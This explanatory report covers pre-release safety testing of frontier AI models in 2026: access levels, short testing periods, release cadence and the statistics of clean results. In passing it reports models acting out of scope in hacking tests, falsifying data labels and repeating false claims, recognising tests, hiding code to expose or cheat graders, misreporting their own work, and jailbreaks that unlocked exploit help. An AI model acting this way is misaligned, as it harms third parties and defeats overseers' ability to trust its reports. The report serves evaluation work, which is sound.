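# Rapid AI model releases and the adequacy of pre-release testing for harms to people and for hacking use

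## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who tests it?

Pre-release testing is the examination of an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, do most of this testing themselves and let a few outside organisations test as well. They look for several kinds of danger, including human impacts and offensive cyber ability. Human impacts are harms to people's health, safety, relationships, rights or fair treatment that arise from a model's use. Offensive cyber ability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either on its own or when a person uses it. The results go to the people who decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

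### From training to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published a long account of how the model went through these steps, which makes it a convenient example.

During training, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, which staff can test while training continues. These early runs can expose faults in the tests as well as in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Some checkpoints inferred that each question had exactly one right answer because a label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". That leak was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring the test.

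OpenAI first required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The company then allowed restricted internal use for a period before opening the model to its staff more broadly as a coding agent.

The main rounds of testing are much broader. They cover answers to people in distress, medical questions, biology, hacking, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Outside organisations join at this stage, but they may not get the exact version the public will use. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, tested a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, tested several pre-release checkpoints. Their results therefore describe versions similar to the released model.

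Safeguards also change during testing, so a finding about them can go out of date before testing ends. Safeguards are measures that stop misuse, such as trained refusals, account checks and classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful). When OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, it found some that got the model to help write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The company added protections against these jailbreaks and continued to test those protections.

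Before OpenAI decided to release Astra, its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, with details too useful to attackers to publish. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outside testers supplied evidence but did not make the decision. OpenAI can also release a model in stages. With GPT-5.6, an earlier model family, it began with a limited preview and continued testing while it prepared a wider release.

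The public learns about this testing mainly from the system card, the developer's report on a model's safety tests, which usually comes out on release day. Some developers call it a model card. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 card as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use inside the company, biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and safeguards. A developer can change a card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September 2026, and one revision corrected health scores in the launch-day version that had come from a wrongly configured test.

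*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that adoption of model cards and system cards is uneven, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Three questions about a model

Testers try to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. They use different set-ups to answer these questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

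Capability tests measure the best work a model can produce. One example for human impacts is HealthBench Professional, which measures how well a model handles clinicians' questions. OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 for Astra, against 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An example for hacking is ExploitGym, a collection of 869 known software flaws. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack on a target machine and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

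A model may never use an ability it has, or may use it where nobody asked, so OpenAI also tests what its models tend to do. For harms to people, it sets up long conversations between a model and a simulated user on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checks each of the model's replies against company policy. For hacking, its staff took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a part of the test infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI treats Astra's result as limited evidence because the test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult problems.

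Testers can also use past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses old conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers keep the opening of each conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 they made their predictions without seeing the outcome. The estimates were informative about misbehaviour after release, and better than estimates from conversations chosen for their difficulty.

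In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model do harm in order to find weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes to be under 18, and tests these rules with hard cases on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six subject areas. To test safeguards against hacking use, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden help and left the model able to do the work. The testers checked that ability on ExploitBench, another set of hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that none of the four organisations found a jailbreak that qualified.

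Refusals can distort a test of what a model is able to do. In a multiple-choice test on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Refusals lowered the first score and the second is a deliberate upper bound, so neither measures the model's true ability. Capability testers therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the training that makes it refuse.

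### Who does the testing, and with what access

The developer's own teams have the most access. They can test any checkpoint, and OpenAI's teams could read the company's internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) when red teaming Astra. They also have the computing power for large-scale testing. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time on AI chips, counting only the model under attack. The weakness of internal testing is the conflict of interest, which is partly why developers also bring in outside testers.

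Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and government. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; Irregular, a security company that tests hacking ability; Apollo Research; and SecureBio. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISSI was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and works with developers under agreements.

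For Astra, OpenAI lists the following outside work:

| Tester | Subject | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Behaviour in simulated hacking challenges and simulated AI safety research | Chain of thought visible; simulated tools, no real network |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; chain of thought visible for part of the period |
| SecureBio | Biological ability and biological safeguards | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints; two versions with safeguards on |
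| Irregular | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, attacks on networks | Closed test environments without public internet access |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in outside content that try to hijack the model | Checkpoint with safeguards on |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | Special interface with feedback on what the safeguards blocked |

Testers can be given much deeper access than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three grades. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Access still counts as black-box if the tester can see the chain of thought, switch off classifiers or use a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next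 word or the verdicts of the classifiers, and may allow the tester to train the model further on new data. White-box access gives the tester a full view of the model's internal workings.

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access to models and little technical information. OpenAI, for instance, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but did not share those results. Black-box testers can try only a small fraction of the requests a model might receive, so they can miss a dangerous ability if they don't find the right prompt. Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's secret design, leaked details of a classifier would help attackers, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage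 most of these risks with measures used in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts.

They also suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or where the release decision depends on the results. Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's top danger level for hacking, seems to belong in the last group. The deepest outside access that OpenAI describes in detail is the grey-box interface it gave the four red-teaming organisations.

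Even with modest access, outside testers can find behaviour that the developer's own tests miss. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which an internet connection appeared to be open by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These results contrast with the zero on OpenAI's planted flags. However, Astra's chain of thought often mentioned that the setting might be a simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how far that influenced the model's actions.

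### Capability thresholds

Risk managers in other fields write down in advance how much risk they will accept, then compare what they find with that standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe this comparison as a separate stage that follows evidence gathering. In frontier AI, the standard is usually a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or halt.

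OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. No single test measures that, so OpenAI uses several and sets an indicative score for each. One test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Its indicative score is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, and Astra scored about 56%. Astra exceeded the indicative score on three of the four tests at this level, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High.

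A rating mostly determines which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI adds monitoring and blocking to a model rated High before public release. Astra's Critical rating in hacking also led to safeguards for use inside the company, but OpenAI judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient and released the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports Critical hacking ratings for both models OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026.

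Turning test scores into a rating takes a fair amount of judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighed all the evidence together when it rated the hacking abilities of two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and placed both below Critical. Developers also use one model's results as evidence about another. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more computation, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference might matter. A score below a threshold is weaker evidence than a score above it, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on what the model could do.

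The framework's three areas do not cover emotional reliance, bad medical advice or unfair treatment. OpenAI tests for several such harms and compares each model with the one before it, but no score on those tests triggers the High or Critical procedures.

### Why harms to people are harder to score than hacking

Part of the reason may be that hacking divides into tasks with a clear end. In ExploitGym, the model gets credit only if it retrieves the flag, and a second check confirms that it used the intended flaw. Testers can run the same task many times on two models and compare how often each succeeds. They can measure the ability this way, but they still have to guess what attackers would do with it.

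Harm to a person seldom has an end point like that. The same reply about fasting may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another with an eating disorder. OpenAI notes that in the riskier conversations about self-harm and violence, the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Simulated users help because the conversation can develop in response to what the model writes. But they can't show how a chatbot affects someone's life outside the test, and dependence on one may take weeks or months to form.

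Scoring health answers also requires more human choices than checking whether a model found the flag in a hacking test. HealthBench gives points for each useful thing an answer contains, so long answers tend to score higher whether or not they serve the reader. OpenAI corrects for this in the Professional version by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction is sensible, but someone had to choose the size of the penalty.

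The scores also do not show how common a harm will be. OpenAI builds its tests for sensitive conversations from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It keeps monitoring those categories after launch, when the people affected are already using the model.

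## How often are models released, and how long do testers get?

### Counting releases

OpenAI released models four, six or eleven times in the first seven months of 2026, depending on what counts as a release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has eleven OpenAI entries for that period in its dated table of models scored on its capability index. Several came out together, so there were six release days. Counting only new version numbers gives four releases: GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. GPT-5.6 was a single launch of three models, which OpenAI describes as a flagship (Sol), a lower-cost option (Terra) and its fastest and cheapest model (Luna).

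The counting rule also affects which companies seem to be speeding up. If every entry in Epoch AI's table counts, then between January and July OpenAI released 5 models in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Anthropic released 4, 3 and 7. Google released 6, 10 and 6, but its figure for 2025 includes several revised versions of the same two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only distinct flagship models and major new versions, and leaves out point releases. From early 2023 to June 2026, it counts 13 releases from Anthropic (6 of them in the last four quarters), 11 from OpenAI (5), 8 from Google (4), 7 from Meta (0) and 5 from DeepSeek (2). SwiftAlerts concluded that, of the five, only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up. Google's pace was flat on this count until a burst in spring 2026, whereas by the count of every entry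 Google released fewer models in 2026 than the year before.

SwiftAlerts seems to have applied its rule loosely. Its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both look like point releases. It also lists no Meta releases in the year to June 2026, although Epoch AI dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and scores it about 20 points above the company's previous best model, Llama 4 Maverick. The acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic is a firmer finding because it appears under both rules.

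Another measure is the time between models that set a new record, as these are the most likely to have abilities nobody has tested before. Epoch AI marks the record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new record came every 66 days on average from September 2024 to August 2025, and every 44 days from then until June 2026. Some models set records by tiny margins (GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, well within the margin of error), so the count somewhat overstates how often something new arrived. The overall rise is clearer, as the top score has climbed by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning.

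OpenAI published safety documents for four releases in 75 days in autumn 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card came out on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two smaller models, is dated 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. The gaps between releases were 34, 19 and 22 days.

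This count is incomplete. OpenAI had already added an appendix on the original GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card on 22 September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's list of its safety documents, also includes a Luna update of 29 October and a card for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a version for the life sciences, came a day after that Luna update. These bring the total to at least seven dated documents on language models in the same 75 days. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026) mentions another model from this period, GPT-6.1 Sol.

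These releases did not all need the same amount of testing. An update to a small model probably raises fewer new questions than a flagship does, and OpenAI can reuse some of its earlier results. But even small releases take work to test. The addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has chapters on users under 18, jailbreaks, health answers, simulated mental-health conversations and the planted flags in hacking tasks.

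### How long outside testers had

A testing period can be measured in three ways that people often confuse: how long before launch the tester started, how many days the tester could use the model, and how many days the tester spent on the evaluation. SecureBio started testing 21 days before GPT-5.5 launched but finished in eight days, two weeks before the launch. METR received o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 15 days before launch and finished its evaluation 12 days later.

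Most of the rows below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect statements from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The GPT-6 Astra row comes from OpenAI's system card, and the GPT-6.2 Astra row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

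| Model and launch date | Tester | Start, in days before launch | Time with access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before | – | – |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | Early March to late June, past the launch | – |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 | 12 days | Up to 12 days |
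| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 | 6 days | Up to 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | METR | – | – | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 | – | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Less than a week | – |
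| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Less than a week | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | – | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | – | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | – | One week | – |
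| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 | – | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 | – | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 2 days at high volume | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 | – | 18 days to final report |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days are three weeks. OpenAI began to recruit experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, but it did not publish how long any of them had the model, so the evidence does not establish that testing lasted seven months. The GPT-4o figure covers a programme in which red teamers saw various versions of the model, and any one version may have had much less testing time.

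Among the recent models, GPT-5 has the longest documented time between testers' first access and launch. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 28 days before launch, and sent preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch. The 28 days are just long enough to include 20 business days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts also spent several weeks testing GPT-5, but it is hardly independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

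The amount of testing possible in a day of access also varies widely. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said that several groups often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. They soon reach the cap and can't run large evaluations before the launch. Apollo had only three days with Astra, but OpenAI let it run tests at high volume for two of them. A week on a shared connection might produce fewer results.

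### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Lack of time can lead a tester to give no verdict at all. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it had in mind to take significant time to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment.

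Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. The decision left the public without a formal judgement from Apollo when Opus 4.6 came out, but it does not imply that Apollo found anything wrong with the model.

Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra, seven months later. In one test, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When asked follow-up questions, though, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or held back corrections.

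These are large samples for three days, but they were hard to interpret. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test, a sign of evaluation awareness. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

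Running the same test more times would not have settled this. Apollo would probably have needed new scenarios that Astra was less likely to recognise as tests, and designing and trying out scenarios takes time. As with Opus 4.6, the testers seem to have been short of time to develop experiments more than time to run them.

### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio gives exact dates for its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, so one can follow what happened inside a testing period:

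- **26 October 2026:** SecureBio received access.
- **30 October:** It sent OpenAI preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** It received updated versions that were candidates for launch.
- **13 November:** It delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.
- **2 December:** SecureBio published a summary of its findings.

The versions shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had the biology classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections that the public would get. This let SecureBio check each layer of protection separately.

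The most important finding came from a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, which measures whether an AI agent can get around the checks that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused every request in the test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio pointed out that a user could apply that help to a harmful sequence.

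The new problem came from a change in the model's trained tendency to refuse, not from greater ability. The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on this test, slightly below the 72.8% scored by the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra.

The versions with full protections blocked every request, so this fault would not have affected the public version on the tasks SecureBio tried. It still mattered because an attacker may find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for users it trusts. In both cases the model's own refusals are the remaining protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

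SecureBio sent its preliminary findings only four days after it got access. A short test can catch a serious fault, at least when the tester has a ready-made benchmark and earlier results to compare with. The rest of the period gave SecureBio time to test the correction. If OpenAI had provided access only in the last week before launch, there would have been very little time to change the safeguards and check them again. OpenAI might have found the fault without outside help, but we can't tell from SecureBio's account.

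Late changes to a model can also make test results out of date. Some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and confusing answers, and Keverenge reports that OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements to the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. SecureBio's results would not cover any change made after its last round of tests. Testers also have to rely on the developer to tell them which version represents the planned release. SecureBio explains in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it had several checkpoints and presented results for the one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

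The testing of one model also overlaps with the release of another. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra the day OpenAI published its addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Is testing time shrinking?

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published record partly supports this complaint, but the two are hard to match because Axios does not name the testers or give dates for particular models.

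METR's work on OpenAI models provides the best available series of testing times, covering the same tester and developer over more than a year. METR had 6 days with o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its time then rose to about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5, before it fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio's time on OpenAI models also grew, from 8 days for GPT-5.5 to 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the 18 days run from first access to final report and include a wait for new versions.

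Anthropic's record looks more like a decline in testing time, but three models are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 only a week before its launch in September 2025, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days that November and had three working days for Opus 4.6 less than three months later.

The GPT-4 and GPT-4o testing programmes ran for months, but almost all testing periods since o1 in September 2024 have been much shorter. Some of the drop may come from a change in the kind of testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside experts to probe the model broadly and give feedback, whereas METR and SecureBio bring tests they have already built. Since o1, the periods have ranged from three days to about three weeks, with no steady trend. The shortest recent ones, UK AISI's on Opus 4.6 and Apollo's on Astra, are consistent with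 what testers told Axios.

Missing data could make testing periods look longer or shorter than they really were. miclchen included only models with a published or approximate testing period and found many others that outsiders had tested for an undisclosed time. Developers may be more willing to publish long periods than short ones, but testers have a reason to mention short periods, which limit what they can conclude. The list covers three developers, and Google appears only once, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, when outside groups had access for "a number of weeks". Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear.

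Testers' workload depends on the number and timing of releases as well as the time they get per model. If a group gets two weeks for each model and the number of models doubles, it has to do twice the work in a year or leave some models out. Releases also tend to cluster. Epoch AI lists eleven new models from seven developers between 8 and 24 July 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.5. In February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out on the same day. An organisation that works with several developers can therefore have overlapping testing periods even if each company gives it reasonable time.

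Testers have little power to ask for more time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies provide access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argues that testing should not concentrate on the weeks before a launch, since a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has begun to try a longer arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before the GPT-6.2 launch, announced on-site work by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's part is a four-month pilot, far longer than any recent testing period in the table. But by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During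 AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which could leave it unable to reach a definite finding even after four months.

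## What does a short testing period leave undone?

Most of the work in an evaluation happens before and after the model answers the test questions. Testers have to design the test, adapt their software to the new model, find ways to get its best performance, fix faults, run everything several times, read what the model did and write up the results. Running an existing test is the easiest part to fit into a few days, so testers who are short of time mainly cut back on the other steps.

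### The steps of an evaluation

Testers design a test around a particular danger. They write tasks that would reveal it, decide what counts as success, and try the tasks on people or older models to learn how hard they are.

Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Testers can use basic prompts, public benchmarks and familiar red-teaming methods, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or repeat failed runs.

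Testers can do some of the design before they receive a model, which weakens this argument a little, but they can't be sure in advance that the tasks will be hard enough. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish the upper bound. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

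Testers next have to adapt their software to the new model. A test of an AI agent needs scaffolding, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and sends back the results. A new model may work badly with scaffolding built for an older one, and its score then understates its ability. Developers can save testers time by providing setup instructions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent.

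If testers cut short elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, the model scores below its real ability and looks safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that too little time can also produce false alarms, because testers have fewer chances to repeat a surprising result.

Debugging matters because a broken task can make a capable model look incapable, and a leaked answer can inflate a score. The full runs begin only after debugging, and they include several attempts at each task because a model's performance varies between attempts.

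Someone also has to read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. METR found that Sol's score on its standard suite of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Anyone who looked only at the final scores could have counted these as successes.

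A quick look at the transcripts may not be enough to catch cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes running tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automated grader marked some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. After skimming them, peralice found the model's explanations plausible and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer reading showed that Fable had misreported numbers in its own code, that the difference changed what its solution did, and that the grader was right.

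Developers can also be involved in what outside testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2.

A short testing period probably also leaves too little time for reading transcripts, since this comes late and takes up people's time, though Charnock and colleagues do not list it among the steps that short periods cut.

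Testers can save time by relying more on what the developer tells them. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the 20 in the EU code. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own. METR could hardly have run that many benchmarks itself in the time. But such evidence is only as reliable as the developer's own testing. It also takes time to study, so a short testing period reduces its value.

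### Running time, shared access and late checkpoints

The full runs can take days even when nothing goes wrong. As an illustration, suppose a tester has 40 tasks, makes 5 attempts at each, and needs 4 hours per attempt:

40 × 5 × 4 = 800 hours

Running 800 hours of attempts, ten at a time, takes 80 hours, or 3.3 days. If the developer then sends a second checkpoint and the tester repeats everything, the total doubles to 1,600 hours of attempts, which take 6.7 days. These figures exclude the time needed for elicitation, debugging and reading 200 transcripts per checkpoint.

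Running more attempts in parallel would save time, but the shared, capped connections that Axios described can prevent this. The cap is more limiting in tests of agents, because a single attempt at a long task may involve hundreds of requests. If the tester in the illustration can run only three attempts at once, testing one checkpoint takes 11 days. A request that fails because of the cap can also interrupt a task partway through, and the tester may mistake the interruption for a failure by the model.

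The tester could make one attempt per task instead of five, which cuts the running time to 16 hours but makes it more likely that they miss something that happens only some of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, and if runs are independent, a tester who made a single attempt would have a 79% chance of seeing no such actions. The chance falls to 31% with five attempts and to about 10% with ten.

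Better access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues point out that grey-box access lets testers see next-word probabilities, which carry more information than one sampled answer, so testers need fewer runs. They do not think better access can fully replace time, because deeper access takes longer to use.

Testers who start early have more time, but the model may change before release, while waiting for the final version leaves them less time to test it. METR's published observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot; the model was released 47 days later, on 9 November. Charnock and colleagues favour 20 business days for testing, but acknowledge that a model may change a good deal in that time.

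When a new checkpoint arrives near the end of testing, the tester has to decide which earlier results to trust. Repeating the whole evaluation is safest. Repeating a sample takes less work, and is enough if the developer can say accurately what it changed. But training can have side effects that the developer doesn't expect, such as the loss of refusals that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

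### What a clean result can rule out

A model that never fails in testing may still fail after release, and simple probability gives a limit on how often. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

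(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 conversations on a sensitive subject and finds no harmful replies. The upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If users have 10 million such conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful replies a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tester can't establish that from 3,000 clean conversations. The tester would need 30 million clean conversations to bring the bound down to one harmful reply a day.

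A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A zero from 50 trials would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 6%, while a zero from 5,000 trials would lower that limit to about 0.06%. Either way, the improvement over Sol would be large enough for a fairly small test to detect, but ruling out a rare failure takes many more runs.

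The bound also depends on two assumptions that tests often break. The trials must be independent, so 30 scripted conversations repeated 100 times each provide less evidence than 3,000 different ones. They must also resemble the situations the bound is supposed to cover. Astra's clean record on OpenAI's planted flags, for example, did not carry over to UK AISI's hacking challenges. More runs of OpenAI's test would have tightened the bound for that test but would not have helped predict the UK AISI result.

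The rule is much harder to satisfy with long agent tasks than with short automated conversations, which testers can easily run in very large numbers. At 4 hours per attempt, 3,000 attempts would take 12,000 hours, or 50 days with ten running in parallel.

### How small updates add up

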